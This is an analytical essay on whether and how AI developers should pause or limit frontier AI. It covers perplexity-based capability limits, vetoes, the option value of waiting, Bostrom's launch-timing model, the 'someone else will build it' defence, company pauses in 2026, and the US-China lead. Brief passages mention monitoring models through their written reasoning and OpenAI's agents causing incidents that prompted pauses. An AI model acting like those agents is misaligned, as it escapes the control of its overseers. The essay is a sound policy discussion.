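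The words "broad" and "strong" also leave room for manipulation. If 70% of scientists counted as a broad consensus, a company could change the result by hiring many of them or by arguing that its critics weren't real experts. Measured public support also depends on the question asked. In a 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, cited by Kestin and Soares, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A person could agree with that and still want companies to build superintelligence, so a poll would have to ask directly whether they should build it.

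### A limit based on perplexity

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki suggests a different approach, in which developers agree on limits to how capable a model can become and don't cross them until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. They would measure capability mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it hasn't seen. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

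Pachocki reports the logarithm of perplexity. If it is a natural logarithm, as is usual, GPT-3.5's score of 0.99 means it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. GPT-4 scored 0.91, or about 2.5 tokens. A later model that scored roughly 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68–0.70, or about two tokens, but he doesn't know what they will be.

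The first limit would apply until researchers reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to the current method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning. Even if the five people never agreed about the risk, they could all check whether a model had crossed the limit, and perhaps whether researchers had reached the milestone.

Pachocki admits four weaknesses:

1. Companies use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare.
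2. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
3. It misses improvements made after a model's initial training, such as teaching it to reason step by step.
4. No one knows the lowest possible score, and near that floor a small improvement may bring a large gain in ability.

The third is probably the most serious. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop just beyond GPT-4's score, they could still have made most of the progress that followed.

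Companies can deal with the first weakness by sharing a test. Microsoft, with permission, ran its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test text and got 0.819. The model divides text into tokens the same way OpenAI's models do, so the scores are directly comparable. But companies could manipulate a shared test. They usually want low perplexity, but under a limit they would want a high score, and they could get one by leaving material that resembles the test out of the training data. Outside evaluators would have to check the training data as well as the score.

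Scher and colleagues' draft treaty limits computing power instead, banning any training run of more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. Inspectors can check this by monitoring chips, without relying on a company's own test, and the limit also covers training that a perplexity limit would miss. However, Scher and colleagues expect models trained with the same computing power to become much more capable as methods improve. A perplexity limit would catch some of that improvement, so using both limits would leave fewer ways around the rules.

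OpenAI wants developers whose AI exceeds a capability limit to demonstrate that their safeguards are sufficient. Developers below the limit wouldn't have to prove anything. The party that puts AI risk at 60% would want a low limit and the party that puts it at 1% would want a high one, so they would still have to bargain over the limit. The milestone also covers only monitoring. A developer could monitor its AI closely and still be unable to correct the problems it found, or could keep full control of the AI and use it to take power.

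Until companies agree on a limit, each can keep building, so those who want restraint also have to persuade the rest. Pachocki set no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the limits "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

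One missing detail is who would judge a developer's evidence. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Dario Amodei wants the thresholds set by a regulator and enforced by law, whereas OpenAI didn't explain the government's role or the consequences for a company that broke the rules. If each company judged its own safeguards, the most easily satisfied company would cross the limit first.

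## Whether holding back alone is different

Refusing to build AI can affect everyone too. If an AI really would cut total existential risk from 12% to 9.8%, a party that stopped anyone from building it would leave humanity with 2.2 percentage points of extra risk, which most people wouldn't have agreed to either.

That is why the principle of conformity covers blocking as well as acting. Bostrom and colleagues call the two situations formally equivalent, "with merely the sign reversed".

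### Spoiler cases

In a spoiler case, a step needs everyone's cooperation, so any one actor can block it. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld promises to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so Baldr has to stay in the underworld.

The veto in the United Nations Security Council works in much the same way. The most pessimistic member decides the outcome, just as the most optimistic developer does when anyone can build. Suppose a resolution would raise humanity's chances by 2 percentage points, and the five permanent members judge as accurately as the five developers in the earlier example. At least one member would wrongly veto it 88% of the time.

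Many real vetoes probably have more to do with national interest. The Soviet Union used its veto to keep new members out of the United Nations, and Russia and China have blocked resolutions on Syria. But when the United States vetoed a 2011 resolution condemning Israeli settlements, it argued that the resolution would get in the way of peace talks, which is a claim about the common good.

The correction for the curse is also reversed. A member should ask what the resolution would be worth if the other four members all supported it and the member's own estimate were the lowest. Under the assumptions that gave the developers a threshold of 5.7 points, a member should veto only if it expects a loss of at least 5.7 points. The good resolution would then fail 28% of the time instead of 88%.

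This equivalence concerns how often a group makes each kind of mistake. It doesn't follow that both mistakes do equal harm, or that people are equally to blame for them.

### When a pause blocks something

A company that stops building AI doesn't prevent its rivals from building it. In the example with five developers, if one never builds, the probability that somebody builds an AI that lowers humanity's chances by 2 points falls from 88% to 82%. The probability that somebody builds one that raises them by 2 points falls from 99.5% to 98.6%. One developer's refusal is about seven times as likely to prevent the harmful AI as the beneficial one, even if that developer refuses without looking at the evidence.

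A state that refuses to sign a treaty can be a spoiler by preventing a pause. If a collective pause needs both the United States and China, either can block it by continuing to build. The most optimistic state then decides for everyone, as in the original curse. A state that insists on keeping an existing global ban is in the opposite position, because its pessimism could deprive everyone of a beneficial AI.

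A developer far ahead of the others comes closest to having a veto over AI itself. If it stops, everyone has to wait until somebody catches up. Bostrom calls this kind of pause "self-limiting" and thinks it has fewer dangers than a government ban. He also writes that it is unclear who is ahead now, and that any lead is a few months.

In the running example, where the AI carries a 6% risk, a six-month delay adds only about 0.04 points to total existential risk. A leader that wrongly pauses for six months therefore does much less harm than one that wrongly builds. If the leader could stop everyone for a century, the mistake would add the full 2.2 points.

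### The value of waiting

A developer that holds back today can usually build later, but releasing a dangerous superintelligence may be irreversible. Holding back therefore has option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known.

Suppose a project has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −12. Starting now has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12, or 1.2. Waiting subtracts 1, but if the developer learns in the meantime whether the project is good, they can go ahead only if it is. Waiting then has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 1, or 5.

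Real tests make mistakes. If a test gives the right answer with probability q, whichever kind of project it is, and the developer follows the result, waiting is worth

0.6 × q × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − q) × 12 − 1 = 10.8q − 5.8.

A pause is valuable only if somebody uses it to learn something. Waiting is worth more than 1.2 only if q, the probability that the test is right, is above about 65%. It is worth 2.8 if q is 80% and −0.4 if q is 50%.

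The benefit of waiting also depends on the harm being irreversible. If the developer could start the project, notice that it was bad and stop after losing only 1, starting now would be worth 5.6, more than waiting for even a perfect test.

But a pause may not be reversible either. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong, including becoming a permanent ban without anyone intending it. If the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, each generation may put the decision off again. In the numerical example, a perfect test would still justify waiting unless the chance of a permanent ban was above 63%. For the test that is right 80% of the time, the limit is 43%. A company's pause is unlikely to exceed those limits, but a global treaty with no end date perhaps could.

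Developers could also lose some of the safety they hoped to gain. If companies stop training models but chips and methods keep improving, AI may advance suddenly when the pause ends. McAleese also says war and a hardware surplus could raise AI risk during a delay.

### If a rival doesn't wait

Holding back has option value only if the developer can still choose after learning more. If a rival builds in the meantime, the developer may learn that the project was a bad idea only after everyone is stuck with it.

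Suppose the developer could stop a rival's identical project by building first, but the rival goes ahead if the developer waits. The result is worth 1.2 whoever builds, less the 1 spent on waiting, so waiting is worth only 0.2. If the rival has a probability p of going ahead, waiting for a perfect test is worth

(1 − p) × 5 + p × 0.2.

Waiting is still better than the 1.2 from building now unless p is above 79%. If the rival is more careless and its project has a 50% chance of being bad, the threshold falls to 54%. A rival can therefore eliminate the option value of waiting, but only if the developer is fairly sure that the rival won't wait too.

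Tan's model is the extreme case, in which the rival is certain to go ahead. In standard theory, firms facing great uncertainty should delay investments they can't reverse, but in Tan's race waiting gives no protection from the other player's catastrophe. In a nuclear standoff, waiting can protect both sides, because both survive if neither fires. Tan doesn't calculate the value of the option to wait, leaving that for future research.

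Reliable monitoring could restore some of it. If a developer could verify that its rival was a year away from being able to launch, it could spend much of that year on safety without fear of losing. But Tan also predicts that a developer that sees its rival about to launch may release its own unsafe AI first in self-defence. Tan proposes combining monitoring with an agreement to share the benefits, so that coming second is less frightening.

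### Doing harm and allowing it

Many people think it is worse to cause harm than to let it happen. The philosopher Philippa Foot gave the example of a driver hurrying to save five people from a rising tide. The driver may go past one person who also needs rescuing, but may not run over somebody trapped on the road.

In the running example, building the AI saves humanity in about 75 of every 1,000 centuries and destroys it in about 53 others, so someone who counts only outcomes should build it. Someone who thinks causing a catastrophe is twice as bad as failing to prevent one should refuse, because 53 × 2 is more than 75. Refusing becomes the better choice once causing a catastrophe is more than about 1.4 times as bad as failing to prevent one, so even a fairly weak version of the distinction reverses the decision.

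Critics doubt that the distinction matters in itself. In an example by the philosopher James Rachels, two men each stand to inherit money if a young cousin dies. One drowns the child in the bath. The other comes in planning to do the same, sees his cousin slip and hit his head, and stands by while the child drowns. The second man only lets the child die, but he hardly seems better than the first. Rachels concluded that killing isn't in itself worse than letting die.

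One reply is that both men want the child dead, and their wickedness may make it hard to see a difference that matters in ordinary cases. The example is of little use for judging a company that declines to build AI for fear of killing people. But it does suggest that a company couldn't excuse itself for withholding a safe, ready cure without good reason.

The distinction between doing and allowing harm also supports some kinds of restraint better than others. A company that closes its own project only allows whatever harm the AI would have prevented. If the AI would have saved lives, a government that seizes another developer's chips is more like someone who holds back a lifeguard than someone who stays on the beach. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would stop even states that hadn't joined, so its members couldn't defend it as merely declining to act and would have to show that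 the AI was too dangerous.

Governments also have a duty to protect their citizens, which companies usually don't. A health ministry that neglects to buy an available vaccine is more to blame than a company that never decided to invent one.

### The cost of delay in lives

If a successful superintelligence could prevent most of the 170,000 deaths that occur each day, then people die because of each day of delay, even if nobody can identify them. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom asks how long people alive today should want to wait while safety research makes AI less dangerous.

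His basic timing model assumes that everybody has a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year until the launch, and lives another 1,400 years on average if it succeeds. AI risk falls by a constant fraction each year. The best time to launch is when one more year of safety research would save as many expected years of life as one more year of ordinary deaths would cost. His formula gives these waiting times:

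| Yearly fall in AI risk | Best wait if AI risk starts at 10% | Best wait if AI risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | None | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 1.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0 years | 1.7 years |

If risk falls by 10% a year, a 10% risk becomes 9% after one year. The waits are longest when research progresses at a moderate rate, because waiting achieves little if research is very slow, and developers soon get most of the benefit of waiting if it is very fast.

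The answer is different for someone who wants only to minimise existential risk. If AI risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year, and the running example's other risks are spread evenly over the century, that person should wait about 24 years, until AI risk is down to 0.8%. Total risk would then be 6.7%, compared with 13.6% if they launched at once, which is the best choice in Bostrom's model.

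The model's death rate is probably too high for a short delay. A 1-in-40 chance of dying each year would mean about 200 million deaths a year, but about 170,000 people die each day, which comes to about 62 million a year, or a little under 0.8% of the world's population. Bostrom chose the higher rate because it corresponds to an average of 40 remaining years of life, but the risk isn't the same in each of those years, since most deaths come late in life. If the formula uses 0.8% instead, someone who puts AI risk at 10%, falling by 10% a year, should wait about four years rather than launch immediately.

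A rough count of deaths also favours short pauses, but only if they reduce the risk from AI. About 31 million people die in six months. Even if a superintelligence would have saved all of them, a six-month pause would be expected to prevent more deaths than it allowed if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by 0.4 percentage points.

Bostrom himself supports some pauses. He expects safety research to progress fastest in the first weeks or months after developers have a finished system to study, and then more slowly for about a year. In his more detailed models, the best policy is therefore often to move quickly until AGI exists and then wait months or a few years before deploying it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

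In one of these models, developers test the AI repeatedly during the pause and launch only when the results look good enough. A single pass hardly distinguishes an AI with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, which passes each test 80% of the time, from one with a 10% chance, which passes 90% of the time. Testing still improves the outcome if developers are willing to stop when the tests go badly, because they can launch earlier after several passes and wait longer after several failures.

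Haggstrom objects that Bostrom counts years of life when many people care about other things, including future generations. He thinks most people would reject outright a chance to live to 1,000 if it carried even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse. He also points out that Bostrom never mentions consent. Haggstrom thinks developers should have the consent of at least a solid majority before they launch a superintelligence, though he doesn't require everyone on Earth to agree.

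Average life expectancy can also rise when a few people gain many years and everyone else dies, which hardly anyone would call a benefit to humanity. Bostrom notes that his risk figure could stand for the expected share of the population that dies. An AI that was certain to kill 97% of people and gave the rest 1,400 years would then raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42.

In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he doesn't endorse its point of view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that it helps to examine the parts separately. The paper also says it doesn't support any policy by itself. Haggstrom thinks these disclaimers let Bostrom avoid responsibility for a conclusion that readers will use anyway.

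*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the focus on people alive now. It argues that hardly anyone would accept devastating costs over the coming decades for benefits over the next billion years, because nobody can predict so far ahead. This unpredictability is a good reason to distrust very precise claims about the distant future. But an AI catastrophe this century would kill people alive today, so the case for a pause doesn't have to rely on benefits in the distant future.

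### "Someone else will build it anyway"

The claim that a rival would build the same thing anyway and the claim that people would die if stopping delayed new cures weaken each other. If rivals would finish at almost the same time, people would get the cures almost as soon, so few would die because one company paused. If rivals are far behind, more people could die because of the pause, but it would also give everyone more time to make AI safe.

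As a moral defence, "someone else will build it anyway" needs several things to be true:

1. Somebody else really would build the AI, and soon.
2. Their AI would be at least as dangerous.
3. The developer's own project would replace theirs, not add to it.
4. The project wouldn't make other developers go faster.

In the earlier example, a developer's AI carries a 9% risk and a rival's carries 10%. If going ahead were certain to stop the rival from building, it would lower total risk only if the rival was otherwise more than 90% likely to build.

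The third condition is much harder to meet, because total risk is 21.4% if both build, compared with 13.6% if only the rival does. Even if the rival would certainly build, the developer has to be at least 89% sure that its own project would stop the rival. Few AI companies can claim to be that sure, since they have been building alongside one another for years. The developer could also help by persuading its rivals to be more careful, as Amodei says Anthropic does, but it would then have to show how much more careful they became.

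Some philosophers think the defence can fail even if all four conditions hold. Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who needs work and is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic scientist will take it. Williams thought George could still have good reason to refuse, because what a person does matters as well as what happens. If George took the job, he would be responsible for the weapons he made, even though the other scientist would otherwise have made them.

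That seems right about responsibility, but it doesn't settle what George should do. If taking the job would save thousands of lives, refusing it would keep his conscience clean, but those people would die. AI developers can make the same reply if they have good evidence for the four conditions.

Rotblat accepted a version of this defence, but he left the bomb project after learning that Germany had given up on building a bomb, because the defence no longer applied. A developer that builds because of a rival should likewise be able to say what evidence about the rival would make it stop.

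Companies that use this defence can also help make it true. If five companies each continue because the other four will, each is correct about the others, but all five might stop if they could do so together. A promise to stop if the others do would test whether a company means what it says. The company would give up nothing unless its rivals agreed.

### Companies that have held back

In 2026, AI companies held back alone both more and less than their arguments suggest. In February, Anthropic dropped an unconditional pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

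Pausing only with a significant lead makes sense for a company that thinks its rivals would use the time to overtake it. But if every company adopts this condition and the leaders are only months apart, nobody pauses. Each company also judges for itself whether its lead is significant.

In July, Amodei signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition with 1,171 signatories from leading AI companies. It warned that automated AI research could outpace people's ability to understand or control the results, and said that companies and countries are under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The signatories wanted American support for an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI, but didn't ask any company to slow down on its own.

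The signatories also included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. Senior scientists at competing companies thus publicly said they wanted a way to slow down together, which is some evidence against the assumption that rivals would never wait. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that no individual actor is willing to stop alone. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

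Later events partly contradicted Gao. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until the end of the month. It paused again in September after further incidents involving its agents, and it reportedly shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI accepted the competitive disadvantage without waiting for its rivals to hold back too.

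In November, Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, as Mynavi News reported. It also adopted a 14-day waiting rule, shorter than the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposed law. He presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards the rules he has proposed.

These pauses show that a leading company can stop some of its work while its competitors continue, and survive for at least a few months. They are weaker evidence that a company would stop competing. OpenAI paused after its own agents had caused serious trouble, when carrying on might have been bad for business too. Six weeks may be long enough to fix a known fault in a model's safeguards, but nobody expects it to be long enough to work out how to control a superintelligence.

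None of these companies blocked anyone else, so their pauses weren't spoiler cases. If they paused unnecessarily, they mostly lost their own money and time. Other people had much less to object to than if the companies had gone ahead and been wrong.

### What an American slowdown would mean for China

The usual objection to a national slowdown is that China would carry on at the same speed and take the lead. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, argues that this is less likely than many people think, because Chinese companies make some of their progress by following American ones.

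Chinese companies have been compared to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader. They can train their models on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation. They can also copy methods that American companies have already tested, or buy the same training material more cheaply a few months later.

ChinaTalk estimates that China is about 6–7 months behind, and would be 13–14 months behind without distillation. The second figure draws on work by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese competitors, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about half.

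On those figures, each doubling of computing power adds roughly three months to a lead. If American companies gave up half of theirs, they would lose about three months of their lead, and perhaps less because Chinese companies would have fewer advances to copy. If they gave up three-quarters, they would lose about six and a half months, which could be nearly the whole lead. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

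A complete halt would be riskier. If American companies stopped for six months and Chinese companies kept their present speed, a seven-month lead would shrink to one month. If Chinese companies advanced at only half that speed because they had less to copy, the lead would still be four months. They could keep learning from models that are already public, so they might not slow down that much at first.

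Delaying releases would probably protect the lead better. If American companies kept each new model private for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, while the American companies could keep improving their models. The delay would also give people more time to test each model before its release, but it wouldn't slow the growth of the abilities that make AI dangerous inside a company.

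ChinaTalk thinks its estimates strengthen the case for American regulation without an agreement with China. They do weaken the claim that the United States must choose between racing and surrendering. But the estimates are uncertain, and American companies are trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its safeguards have cut the amount of data copied through distillation by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the safeguards keep working, the American lead should grow. But China's progress would then depend less on American models, so an American slowdown would do less to slow China.
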